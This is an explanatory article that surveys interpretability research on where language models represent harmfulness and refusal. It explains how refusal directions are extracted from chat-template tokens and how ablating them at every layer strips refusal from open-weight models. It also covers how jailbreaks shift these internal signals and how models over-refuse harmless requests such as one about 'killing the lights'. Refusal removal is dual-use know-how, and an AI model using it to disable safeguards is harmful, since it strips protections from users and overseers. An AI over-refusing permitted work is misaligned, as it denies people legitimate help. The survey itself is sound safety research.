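# Editing chat-template and end-of-instruction tokens to change refusal in language models

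## Chat templates, hidden states and edits to them

A chat model is a language model trained to answer users' requests and to decline some of them, which researchers call refusal. Refusal usually begins in the first words of a reply, with a phrase such as "I cannot". When a model's weights are public, anyone can record the vectors it computes while producing a reply, change some of them during the computation, and check whether the model still refuses. Much of this work concerns the last token of the request and the few formatting tokens that software adds after it, because several experiments have found signals for harm and refusal there.

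The harmless question "How do I kill the lights in my room?" can be used to locate that stretch. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a nearly identical question as its example of a harmless instruction. The question contains the violent verb "kill", and some models refuse requests because of such a word alone. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal.

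### The request as a sequence of tokens

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single symbols. A chat model still continues one sequence of tokens, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains, so extra tokens in that sequence have to mark the speakers and turns. The chat template is the fixed pattern that supplies these tokens. Each model family has its own template, and a model performs much worse with the wrong one because it was fine-tuned with one particular pattern.

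Meta gives the pattern for its Llama 3 models in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. With no system message (the optional opening text in which a developer sets the model's general behaviour), the question about the lights becomes 20 tokens:

| Position | Counted from the end | Token | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −20 | marker for the beginning of the text | template, before the request |
| 2 | −19 | marker that opens a role header | template, before the request |
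| 3 | −18 | the word "user" | template, before the request |
| 4 | −17 | marker that closes a role header | template, before the request |
| 5 | −16 | two newlines | template, before the request |
| 6–14 | −15 to −7 | How, do, I, kill, the, lights, in, my, room | request |
| 15 | −6 | ? | **last instruction token**, t_inst |
| 16 | −5 | marker for the end of the turn | template token |
| 17 | −4 | marker that opens a role header | template token |
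| 18 | −3 | the word "assistant" | template token |
| 19 | −2 | marker that closes a role header | template token |
| 20 | −1 | two newlines | **final template token**, t_post-inst |

From here on, "template tokens" means only the five at positions 16 to 20, which the papers call post-instruction tokens. They are the same whatever the user asks. The model computes its probabilities for the first word of the reply at position 20. If software leaves out the assistant header (positions 17 to 20), a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

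Llama 2 has a sparser template. According to Meta, it puts the user's text between an opening and a closing instruction marker and has no separate header for the assistant, so the reply comes right after the closing marker. The tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) splits these markers into ordinary tokens. The token lists in hamel.dev's *Tokenization Gotchas* show the closing marker as four tokens: a square bracket, a slash, a run of capital letters and another square bracket. Mistral, a French developer, also used to encode its markers as plain text. Mistral's *Control Tokens* explains why it moved to control tokens, which are single vocabulary entries reserved for structure. They take up less of the sequence and make it harder for text inside a message to pass for a turn boundary.

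Alibaba's Qwen models use control tokens and a layout similar to Llama 3's. Qwen's *Key Concepts* describes each turn as a start marker, the role name, a newline, the message and an end marker. Five template tokens again follow the question about the lights: the end marker, a newline, the start marker for the next turn, the word "assistant" and a final newline. The documentation also gives a default system message, but it comes before the request.

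More recent templates follow a similar design but differ in the details. Meta renamed the header and end-of-turn markers for Llama 4 but kept their functions. Liquid AI's *chat template* for one of its models opens every assistant turn with an empty reasoning block, which puts more fixed tokens between the request and the reply. Experimenters usually count positions backwards from the end, so the same number can refer to different tokens in different models. Position −5 is the end-of-turn marker in Llama 3, but it falls on the user's text in Llama 2, whose closing marker is four tokens long. An added or missing newline also shifts the count. *Tokenization Gotchas* describes a case in which a server's version of a prompt silently dropped a newline that was present in the training data.

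### Hidden states and the causal mask

A model turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers, 32 of them in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The vector that the model holds for one token at one layer is a hidden state. Each layer adds to the vector that arrives from below:

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

Here i is the position and l the layer. The term m comes from a small network, the MLP, that works on each position separately. The term a comes from attention, the only part of a layer that moves information between positions. (Because each layer adds to a running total, researchers also call the hidden state a residual-stream activation.)

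Attention computes a query, a key and a value vector from every hidden state. To update position i, it compares that position's query with the key at each position, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values. Each layer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads. The causal mask sets the weight to zero for every position later than i, so a hidden state can depend only on its own token and earlier ones.

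Each layer adds information to a position's hidden state only from positions further left. The hidden state of "kill" at position 9 is therefore the same at every layer whether the words after it mention the lights or a neighbour. Likewise, the hidden states at positions 1 to 5 depend only on the template's fixed tokens and cannot contain anything about the request. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) leaves the opening part of the template out of its analysis for this reason.

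The question mark at position 15 is the first place where a hidden state can depend on the complete request. The hidden states at the five template tokens after it can too, either by attending to the request directly or by attending to earlier template tokens that carry information about it. Zhao and colleagues point out that the last instruction token and the final template token both have access to the entire instruction, and that they differ only in that the final template token also has access to the template tokens after the instruction. The mask determines only what information these positions can hold, so experiments are needed to find out what they do hold.

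Because the mask stops later tokens from altering the hidden states of earlier ones, software can compute each token's keys and values once, store them in a key-value cache, and reuse them, as Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes. The model processes the 20 prompt tokens in one pass, fills the cache, and then computes only one new position for each token it generates, reading the earlier keys and values from the cache. Servers also share cached entries between requests that open with the same system prompt, which Real Python's *key-value cache (KV cache)* calls prefix caching. This works because the hidden states of the opening tokens don't depend on the request that follows. Editing a hidden state at a template token changes the keys and values computed from it, and the altered entries stay in the cache for the whole reply.

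### Directions, addition and ablation

To edit a hidden state in a purposeful way, a researcher needs to know which change to make. The usual method compares averages. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the hidden states at a given layer and template token, and subtracted one mean from the other:

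r = (mean hidden state on harmful prompts) − (mean hidden state on harmless prompts)

The vector r is called the difference-in-means vector. Subtracting the means cancels what the two groups share on average, such as the presence of a template or the grammar of a request, and leaves what differs between them. The length of r is the distance between the two means. Dividing r by its length gives the unit vector r̂, which has the same direction.

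What r represents depends on how the researcher sorts the prompts. Arditi and colleagues sorted by harmfulness, but they also used a quick estimate of refusal to discard harmful prompts that a model was likely to accept and harmless ones it was likely to refuse. The harmful prompts in their data are therefore nearly the same as the refused ones, and they call r the refusal direction. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) sorts prompts by whether the model refused them. Zhao and colleagues define a harmfulness direction by contrasting harmful with harmless prompts at the last instruction token instead of at a template token. All three use the same arithmetic. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that the groups, the positions and the scaling rule together determine the resulting direction.

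Two edits then use the vector. Activation addition shifts a hidden state x by r:

x′ = x + r

Many papers write this with an adjustable strength, x′ = x + α r̂, as *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) does. A negative α pushes the state the other way. Directional ablation removes the part of x that lies along r and keeps everything at right angles to it:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

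The dot product r̂ · x is a single number, the component of x along the direction, and the formula subtracts exactly that much.

As a two-dimensional example, suppose that two harmful prompts give the hidden states (5, 5) and (7, 3), and two harmless prompts give (2, 1) and (4, −1). The means are (6, 4) and (3, 0), so r = (6, 4) − (3, 0) = (3, 4). Dividing r by its length, 5, gives r̂ = (0.6, 0.8).

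Suppose the question about the lights is the harmless prompt at (2, 1). Its component along r̂ is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Addition moves it to (5, 5), among the harmful prompts, and raises the component to 7. Ablation instead subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) from (2, 1), which leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose component along r̂ is zero.

The harmful state (5, 5) has a component of 7, so ablation subtracts (4.2, 5.6) and again gives (0.8, −0.6). The harmful and harmless prompts now have the same state. They match exactly because each harmful state in this example is a harmless one plus r, whereas real prompts differ in thousands of other ways. In general, ablation makes the means of the two groups equal at the layer and position where the researcher measured r.

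Ablation is also different from subtracting r. Subtraction would take (2, 1) to (−1, −3), which has a component of −3 and is further in the harmless direction than either harmless prompt. Addition and subtraction move every state by the same amount, while ablation moves each state by its own component along r, so it barely changes a state whose component is close to zero.

### Activation patching

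Activation patching is another kind of edit, and it doesn't require a direction. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, saves the internal values from one run, and copies a chosen value into the same place in the other. The Alignment Forum post *Refusal mechanisms: initial experiments with Llama-2-7b-chat* describes a simple version with 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests, all of the form "Tell me how to make a …" with only the object changed. The model runs on a harmless request with one hidden state copied from a harmful run. The experimenters measure the effect as the model's score for "Sorry" as the first word of the reply minus its score for "Sure".

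Leong and colleagues write the effect of a patch as a difference:

indirect effect = m(original prompt, with the value replaced) − m(original prompt)

Here, m is whatever the experimenter measures, such as the probability that the model complies. If that probability were 0.02 on a harmful prompt and rose to 0.60 after a single position was patched from a harmless prompt, the indirect effect of that position would be 0.58. The swap requires matching positions in the two prompts, so Leong and colleagues pair harmful and harmless instructions with the same number of tokens.

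Patching copies the entire hidden state from another run, including information about the topic of that run's request. It can therefore show that a position matters, but it doesn't easily show which part of the hidden state causes the effect. Addition and ablation change only one direction in the hidden state, but they depend on having found the right direction.

### Where a direction comes from and where an edit goes

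The place where a researcher measures a direction, its extraction site, need not be the place where the edit happens, its edit site. Each consists of a layer and one or more positions. Published experiments combine them in quite different ways:

| Experiment | Extraction site | Edit site |
|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues, addition, Llama 3 8B | end-of-turn marker (−5), layer 12 | layer 12, every token |
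| Arditi and colleagues, ablation, Llama 3 8B | end-of-turn marker (−5), layer 12 | every layer, every token |
| Zhao and colleagues, harmfulness direction | last instruction token | same layer, all tokens of the instruction |
| Zhao and colleagues, refusal direction | final template token | same layer, all tokens of the instruction |
| *Refusal mechanisms*, Llama 2 7B | attention heads at the first template token | layers 5 to 10, first template token only |

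Extracting a refusal direction from a template token does not show whether editing only that token would be enough to change refusal. In the first two rows of the table, the edit is applied to every other token as well. The extraction site also varies between models within one paper. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* takes hidden states from the last prompt token in Qwen3-8B and from position −5 in Llama-3.1-8B.

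Edit sites vary just as much in research outside refusal. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) lists four in current use: all prompt tokens, the last prompt token, all generated tokens, or all prompt and generated tokens. On a Llama model, its experiments multiply the added vector by at most 3 when adding it to every token and by as much as 80 when adding it to the last prompt token alone. Comparing sites at one fixed strength could therefore favor whichever edit that strength suits.

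For refusal, the important comparison is between a template-only edit, which changes only the template tokens, and a sequence-wide edit, which changes every token, including those the model generates. For the question about the lights and a 500-token reply, a template-only edit changes 5 positions and a sequence-wide edit changes about 520. Given the architecture, the template-only edit could have as much effect on the model's behaviour as the sequence-wide edit, or less, because every generated token can attend to both the edited template tokens and the request, which a template-only edit leaves unchanged.

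## Where harmfulness and refusal are represented

The causal mask lets the last instruction token and every template token after it hold information about the whole request. In a 2025 study, Zhao and colleagues concluded that models represent harmfulness mainly at the last instruction token and refusal mainly at the final template token. Leong and colleagues, also in 2025, traced how information about the request reaches the template tokens. In 2026, other researchers repeated parts of this work on newer models, and some of the results did not replicate.

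### Clusters of hidden states

Chat models refuse most harmful requests and accept most harmless ones, so a hidden state that differs between the two groups could reflect harm, refusal or both. Zhao and colleagues separated harm from refusal by examining harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless requests that it refused. Llama 3 8B, for example, refused to explain how to "strangle options", a strategy for trading financial options.

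The experiment used Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. At each layer and position, the experimenters averaged the hidden states of refused harmful requests to get one cluster centre, and those of accepted harmless requests to get another. They then computed a clustering score for each mistake:

s(h) = cos(h, centre of refused harmful) − cos(h, centre of accepted harmless)

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors after each is divided by its length. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. A hidden state with a similarity of 0.72 to the refused harmful centre and 0.64 to the accepted harmless centre has a score of 0.08. Any positive score places a hidden state in the refused harmful cluster.

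The mistakes are informative because each shares one property with each cluster. An accepted harmful request resembles the refused harmful cluster in being harmful and the accepted harmless cluster in being accepted. Whichever cluster it falls in shows which property matters more at that position. On average, the answer reversed between the two positions:

| Requests | Cluster at the last instruction token | Cluster at the final template token |
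|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | refused harmful | accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | accepted harmless | refused harmful |

The pattern at the last instruction token held across the layers of all three models. The pattern at the final template token appeared in early layers of Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers of Llama 2.

Zhao and colleagues also averaged the score over all layers, giving each request one number for harmfulness and one for refusal. In Llama 2, the two numbers are positively correlated for requests the model handles correctly. But harmless requests that the model refuses have low harmfulness scores, and many harmful requests that it accepts have positive harmfulness scores.

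The accepted harmful requests differed slightly between the two positions. The models refused nearly everything in AdvBench and JailbreakBench, two standard collections of harmful requests, so the experimenters added a third, SORRY-Bench, to find enough accepted ones. Accepted requests were easier to find for the last instruction token, because there the experimenters classified requests by how the model responded without the template tokens, and models refuse less often in that condition. A model may well refuse some of those requests under its normal template, which would make it less surprising that they are near the refused harmful cluster. The refused harmless requests don't have this problem, so they are cleaner evidence.

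To check that the last instruction token is special, Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis at the two tokens before it and at every template token, averaging the score over layers 9 to 20. In all three models, the last instruction token was the only one where both kinds of mistake fell in the cluster that matched their harmfulness.

Unlike the template tokens, the last instruction token also changes from one request to the next. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured a harm direction at this position and found that the token ending the instruction explained prompts' scores along it in 71 of 75 pretraining runs. If harmful prompts in a dataset tend to end in a word and harmless ones in a full stop, the difference in means will pick up punctuation as well as harm. In an example pair from Leong and colleagues, the harmless request ends in a full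 stop and the harmful one ends in the word "software". The refused harmless requests that Zhao and colleagues print end in question marks, while some of the harmful requests have no final punctuation. Punctuation could therefore account for part of the clustering.

The final token probably doesn't account for all of the agreement between models. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* also compared prompts' scores after subtracting the average for each final token. The scores still correlated across models trained on the same data recipe, with a mean corrected correlation of 0.74, about the same as for the refusal direction.

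### Two directions from the same prompts

Zhao and colleagues computed their harmfulness and refusal directions from these clusters, each at its own position. For both directions, they used mainly harmful prompts that the model refused and harmless prompts that it accepted. The directions therefore differ mostly in the position of the hidden states and hardly at all in the prompts.

In Llama 2, the average cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions is about 0.1. This is low compared with the similarity between hidden states from held-out refused requests and the refusal direction, which averages 0.57 (for accepted requests, the average is −0.14). But it is higher than chance, since two unrelated directions in a space of several thousand dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.012, a figure that Reblitz-Richardson (2026) calculates for the 7-billion-parameter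 model OLMo-3 in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*.

A low similarity doesn't by itself show that the model has two concepts, since it might encode one concept differently at two positions. In Reblitz-Richardson's measurements on OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, similarity depended heavily on position. It was 0.16 between a harmfulness direction at the instruction token and a refusal direction further downstream. When both directions were measured at the instruction token, it was 0.977 (after rescaling each dimension to the same variance), because the two sets of prompts overlapped heavily.

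The similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions also depends on the layer. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, computed both directions in Llama-3.1-8B from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. The directions were most similar around layer 12 and most clearly separated between layers 20 and 28. An average over layers, like the figure for Llama 2, can hide this variation.

Steering gives some evidence about what each direction does. Zhao and colleagues added each one to the hidden states of harmless requests, one layer at a time, and counted refusals. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced its highest refusal rate, 94%, at layer 9, and the refusal direction reached 100% at layer 11. Chua and colleagues found the two directions most alike near these layers in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, so similar effects are expected. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness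 direction produced far fewer refusals than the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a harmfulness signal contributes to refusal but is not always sufficient to cause it.

### The reply-inversion task

Because both directions can cause refusals, counting refusals can't show whether they represent different things. The reply-inversion task gets around this by asking a question to which a harmful request calls for an affirmative answer. For the question about the lights, it works as follows:

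1. The experimenters put the request after the words "User wants to".
2. They add a question about whether the request could cause harm, and tell the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.
3. They run the model without an edit. It should answer "No" for the lights and "Certainly" for a harmful request.
4. They add or subtract one of the directions at a chosen layer and count how often the answer changes.

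If adding a direction raises the model's estimate of harm, the answer about the lights should change from "No" to "Certainly". If it only makes the model more inclined to refuse, the answer should stay "No". Zhao and colleagues report this pattern for Qwen2, and similar ones for Llama 3 and for other wordings of the question:

| Request | Edit | Answer without the edit | Tendency with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
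| Harmless | add the harmfulness direction | No | Certainly |
| Harmless | add the refusal direction | No | No |
| Harmless | subtract the refusal direction | No | Certainly |
| Harmful | subtract the harmfulness direction | Certainly | No |
| Harmful | subtract the refusal direction | Certainly | Certainly |

The last two rows are the most informative. Subtracting the harmfulness direction from a harmful request changes the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction leaves it at "Certainly". If the refusal direction represented harm, subtracting it should also have made the request seem harmless and produced "No".

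A reader on the forum LessWrong asked whether answering "No" counts as refusing. In this task, "No" is the correct answer to a question about a harmless request, and the model isn't declining to do anything. This doesn't affect the result for the harmfulness direction, which depends only on whether the model's answer about harm changes, but it makes the result for the refusal direction harder to interpret. When the answer stays "No" after the refusal direction is added, the direction could be promoting "No" or having no effect. The third row suggests it has an effect, since subtracting it tends to produce "Certainly". But a direction that promotes negative openings over affirmative ones would give the same results as one that represents a decision to refuse.

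Zhao and colleagues also added the two directions at different tokens. They added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question about harm. They added the refusal direction to all input tokens, including the template tokens, because it had almost no effect in this task when restricted to the instruction tokens. Some of the contrast between the directions might therefore come from the location of the edits, since an edit at the template tokens acts after the model has processed the question about harm. Adding the harmfulness direction at every token would help separate the effect of the direction from the effect of the location.

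In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues kept the edit site fixed. They extracted a harmful-minus-harmless direction at each position in their sweep and added each one to the tokens before the question. The direction from the last instruction token changed the most answers in both Qwen2 and Llama 3. This supports their view of that position, but the test isn't neutral, because a direction measured on the user's text may suit that text's hidden states better than one measured on template tokens.

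Reblitz-Richardson repeated the steering on newer models. A harm direction changed 33% of answers in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama result failed a stricter test that compared the harm direction with random directions of the same length. In that test, the harm direction changed no answers and even pushed them slightly towards "safe". Zhao and colleagues compared their two directions with each other, not with random directions of equal length, so it would be worth running the same control on their Llama 3 result. For now, the evidence from reply inversion is stronger for the Qwen models than for the Llama models.

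### Differences between kinds of harm

A single harmfulness direction averages over many kinds of harm. Zhao and colleagues computed separate directions for the categories in CatQA, a dataset of harmful questions sorted by type of risk. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 to those of the other categories. The corresponding average for refusal directions was 0.89.

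Part of that gap may come from the positions themselves. Reblitz-Richardson measured how many dimensions the variation between prompts effectively fills (the participation ratio) at the template token just before the assistant header, or at the equivalent token in GPT-OSS-20B. The ratio was 8.6 in Qwen2.5-7B, 10.2 in Llama-3.1-8B, 12.8 in GPT-OSS-20B and 14.7 in OLMo-3. At content tokens in the prompt, it was above 33 in the three models with a reported comparison. When hidden states vary along so few dimensions, directions computed from them tend to be similar whatever they represent. In OLMo-3, two directions at the template token could have a similarity of about 0.4 by chance.

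The steering results don't have this weakness. Using harmful requests about hate, harassment and violence in the reply-inversion task, Zhao and colleagues subtracted the harmfulness direction of one category at a time and counted how often Qwen2 answered "No":

| Direction subtracted | "No" answers at the best layer |
|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 100% |
| Adult content | 100% |
| Average of all categories | 52% |
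| Political campaigning | 32% |

Every row uses the same edit site and test requests, so the differences must come from the directions. Qwen2 apparently represents hateful and adult content similarly and political campaigning quite differently. If so, an edit or detector that uses one average direction would work much better for some harms than for others.

Refusal directions seem to vary less in their effect. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) describes an experiment that extracted refusal directions for eleven categories in Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Steering along any of them changed refusal about equally well, and the directions differed mainly in their effect on how the model phrased its refusals. The same paper reports a similar effect from its own experiment in Gemma 2 9B, where adding a direction for harmful content to prompts that asked the model about itself raised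 the frequency of words about content safety from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens.

### How the template tokens acquire the signal

Any information about harm in the template tokens must have reached them through attention. Leong and colleagues studied the next step, in which information moves from the template tokens to the final token, in six models: Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The harmful prompts in their length-matched pairs came from JailbreakBench.

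They began with attention weights. For each head, they added up the weights that the final template token gives to all the tokens in a region (either the request or the template tokens) and averaged the sum over prompts. The attention shift is the difference between harmful and harmless prompts:

attention shift to a region = mean weight on the region (harmful) − mean weight on the region (harmless)

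Suppose that at position 20 of the lights example, an attention head puts a total weight of 0.50 on the request and 0.20 on the template tokens. If a harmful request of the same length gives totals of 0.30 and 0.40, the attention shift is −0.20 for the request and +0.20 for the template.

Most attention heads behave similarly on harmless and harmful requests, but those that change a lot tend to move attention from the request to the template when the request is harmful. For example, one head at layer 17 of Llama 3 8B attends to the noun "tea" in a harmless request about green tea, but to the word "assistant" in the template when the request is harmful.

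Llama 2 is an exception. Averaged over heads, its attention does leave the request, but most of it goes to the very first token of the sequence:

| Model | First token | Everything before the request, including the first token | Request | Template tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | +0.150 | +0.153 | −0.178 | +0.025 |
| Llama 3 8B | +0.0003 | +0.005 | −0.050 | +0.045 |

A head's attention weights sum to one, so the last three columns in each row add to zero. The first token can't contain anything about the request. Researchers call such a token an attention sink, which receives a head's attention weight when the head has nothing to retrieve. Leong and colleagues interpret the Llama 2 result this way.

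Attention weights show where a head reads from but not whether the information affects refusal, so Leong and colleagues used activation patching. As a quick measure of compliance, they used m, the component of a hidden state along the difference between the mean final-layer hidden states of harmless and harmful prompts at the final template token. m is high when the state resembles those of harmless prompts. In cross-validation, it classified 98.7% of prompts correctly.

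The experimenters ran a harmful prompt and its harmless partner and saved the value vectors in every attention head. They then recomputed the final template token of the harmful prompt, replacing the values from only one region (the request or the template) with those from the harmless prompt. They never patched the final token itself, because m is measured there. They ranked the heads by the effect of patching both regions together, then patched more and more heads in that order, separately for each region.

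To compare models, they divided each effect by the full difference between the two prompts. The normalized indirect effect should therefore be:

(m of the patched harmful prompt − m of the harmful prompt) / (m of the harmless prompt − m of the harmful prompt)

If m is −4 for the harmful prompt, 6 for the harmless one and 2 after patching, the patch closed 6/10 of the gap, so the effect is 0.6.

The formulas in the paper don't give this result. In their first version, Leong and colleagues subtract the harmless value in the numerator and reverse the sign of the divisor, which gives (2 − 6) / (−4 − 6) = 0.4. A patch with no effect would score 1, and one that closed the whole gap would score 0. The printed formula is almost certainly a mistake, because their text describes effects that grow as they patch more heads, and their general definition of an indirect effect subtracts the unpatched value.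 The revised version, from the same year, still has the reversed divisor.

Patching the template values in a few important heads had a large effect, while patching the request values in the same heads had little. In most of the models, the two effects still differed widely when the experimenters patched many more heads. They plotted the results as curves without listing the values. The plot scales run up to 0.8 for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3 8B and up to 0.6 for the other three models, which suggests that patching the template closed more than half of the gap at best, but not all of it.

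The request may still matter a lot. When Leong and colleagues patched the values of the request, the template tokens kept the values already computed from the harmful version. The experiment therefore compares two routes from the request to the final token, a direct one and an indirect one through the earlier template tokens. Most of the signal takes the indirect route. In the lights example, positions 16 to 19 would collect information from the request, and position 20 would then read it from them.

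The measure of compliance is also a limitation. It is derived from harmful and harmless prompts, so it could reflect any difference between them that reaches the final token, including differences unrelated to refusal. However, Leong and colleagues checked actual replies in a separate experiment and found that patching template values during generation made the models comply much more often.

They also patched whole hidden states at each layer and template position. The strongest effects came from the middle layers at positions before the final one, which fits the idea of an indirect route. In a small case study with Gemma 2 2B, they added a quotation mark to the end of two requests that differed only in one noun. The quotation mark also had strong effects in the middle layers, much like a template token. Models seem to store information about preceding text in punctuation generally, and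 template tokens may be one instance of this.

*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) found further evidence that the signal builds up before the final token. Its experiments on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B patched small windows of tokens around either the final token or an earlier one, which it calls the refusal onset token. With windows of one or three tokens, patching around the onset token caused more refusals, at best above 60%, compared with about 30% for the final token. With six tokens, the window around the final token reaches back into the earlier stretch, and patching it caused slightly more refusals than patching around the onset token.

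Attention is only part of the mechanism. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson attributed 38% of what the model writes into the template token at its decision site to the MLPs, and the rest to attention, spread across many heads. The ten most important heads account for 45% of the refusal-specific contribution from attention, and reaching 80% takes 67 heads. A few heads can have a large effect in a patching experiment, as in Leong and colleagues' results, even when others also contribute.

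### Whether models use the harmfulness signal

A probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states, can show that a hidden state contains information about harmfulness, but not that later parts of the model use it. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) therefore measured separately how well a probe can detect harm and how strongly a hidden state supports refusal. Probes could already detect harm in base models, which have not been trained as assistants. In the instruction-tuned versions, MLPs added more support for refusal than in the base models and did so more specifically for harmful prompts. Models evidently learn to distinguish harmful text before they learn to refuse it.

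Reblitz-Richardson found similar results in OLMo-3. The refusal direction in the finished model had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 to the corresponding direction in the base model, so most of it seems to have developed after pretraining.

In the same work, Reblitz-Richardson tested whether refusal depends on the harmfulness signal by swapping internal values between closely matched pairs of requests that call for opposite judgements, then measuring the change along the refusal direction at the template token. Swapping only the part of those values along a single harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect in OLMo-3, 38% in Qwen2.5-7B and 59% in Llama-3.1-8B. Harmfulness therefore appears to influence refusal, but one direction captures only some of what refusal depends on. The evidence from OLMo-3 is limited because the model rarely refuses, rejecting only about 17% of the most severe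 requests in the test.

These experiments also suggest that refusal is determined at different depths in different models. In Llama-3.1-8B, swapping out the harmful content consistently weakened the refusal signal in layers below 15, but not at layer 16. In OLMo-3, the swap still weakened the signal at the corresponding layer. An edit to the harmfulness signal at a given depth could therefore work in one model but come too late in another.

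In at least one model, the harmfulness direction had little influence on the output. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied refusal across languages in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The difference between harmful and harmless prompts was clearest at layer 9. The change in hidden states that accompanies refusal grew steadily towards the late layers, and its cosine similarity to the harmfulness direction never exceeded 0.10. When the experimenters added the harmfulness direction at layer 10, its effect on refusal words faded before the output. These results are consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that the two directions are distinct, but they don't show the strong effect of harmfulness on refusal that Zhao and colleagues found in Llama 3.

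### Evidence from newer and larger models

The two original studies covered models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and Zhao and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to larger ones. Chua and colleagues, who studied the largest models in the later work, found separable harmfulness and refusal directions in five model families, at sizes from 7 to 14 billion parameters. They also scored each layer of Llama-3.1-70B by how distinct the two directions are and how well each matches its counterpart in the model's replies. The scores for the 70-billion and 8-billion models followed nearly the same curve when layers were compared by relative depth. This suggests that the geometry is similar in much larger models, though the scores don't show what the directions do there.

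Jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals, provide another test of whether the harmfulness and refusal signals can change separately. Zhao and colleagues found that several kinds of jailbreak lowered the refusal score while the harmfulness score often stayed high. Attempts to persuade the model sometimes lowered both scores. Chua and colleagues examined successful jailbreaks at layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B and found that prompts assigning the model a persona lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. Prompts that disguised the request as code lowered both signals. Prompts reworded by another model lowered the harmfulness signal but raised the refusal signal, yet the model still complied.

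A jailbreak that succeeds despite raising the component along the refusal direction is a problem for the simplest version of Zhao and colleagues' account, in which that direction at the template tokens determines whether the model refuses. Refusal evidently depends on more than the component along one direction at one late layer.

*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) compared directions from the instruction tokens and the template tokens in conversations where an attacker works towards a harmful request over several turns. The instruction-token directions separated the groups more reliably, and the two kinds of direction had low cosine similarity. However, the template-token directions contrasted successful with failed attacks, so they aren't refusal directions in quite the same sense as Zhao and colleagues'.

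Findings on over-refusal may conflict. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) projected hidden states from layer 12 onto two dimensions and found that harmless prompts the model refused overlapped with prompts it accepted. Zhao and colleagues found that these groups overlapped at the last instruction token but separated at the final template token. A two-dimensional projection can hide a separation in the thousands of remaining dimensions, so the overlap is only weak evidence against a distinct refusal signal at the template.

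## Removing a refusal direction at every position

In June 2024, Arditi and colleagues removed one refusal direction from each of 13 chat models, at every layer and token position. The models then refused far fewer harmful requests. Experiments that edit a refusal direction usually use this method as their baseline.

### Selecting one vector

The 13 models came from five families: Qwen (1.8, 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters), Yi (6 and 34 billion), Gemma (2 and 7 billion), Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion) and Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion). In each model, the experimenters computed a difference-in-means vector at every template position and layer. Llama 3 8B has five template tokens and 32 layers, which gives 160 candidate vectors.

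To choose between the candidates, they used 32 harmful and 32 harmless validation prompts, separate from the 128 of each that they had used to compute the means. Generating full replies for every candidate would have been slow, so they looked only at the first token of the reply. Each model family begins its refusals with one or two characteristic tokens, such as the "I" of "I cannot" in Llama 3. If P is the total probability of those tokens, then:

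refusal metric = log(P / (1 − P))

The metric is 0 when P is 50%, positive when refusal is more likely than not, and negative otherwise. Each candidate went through three tests:

| Test | Edit | Prompts | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes refusal | ablate the candidate | harmful | lowest mean refusal metric wins |
| Induces refusal | add the candidate | harmless | mean refusal metric above 0 |
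| Changes little else | ablate the candidate | harmless | KL divergence below 0.1 |

The KL divergence measures how much the edit changes the first token's probabilities, and is 0 if they stay the same. The experimenters also excluded the last fifth of the layers, where ablation might only stop the model from producing a word like "I". In Llama 3 8B, this left 130 candidates.

The selected vector for that model had a mean metric of −9.7 when ablated and 7.7 when added. For a single prompt, these values would correspond to refusal probabilities of about 0.006% and 99.95%. Llama 3 70B barely passed the second test, with a metric of 0.13, which would correspond to a refusal probability of about 53%.

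The metric can be wrong about individual replies. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) point out in *COSMIC* that a reply can begin with "I" without refusing, as in "I can do that!"

The selected vector came from the final template token in nine models, from the token before it in one, and from position −5 in three. The layer it came from ranged from about a quarter to more than three quarters of the way through the model.

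### Effects on refusal and general ability

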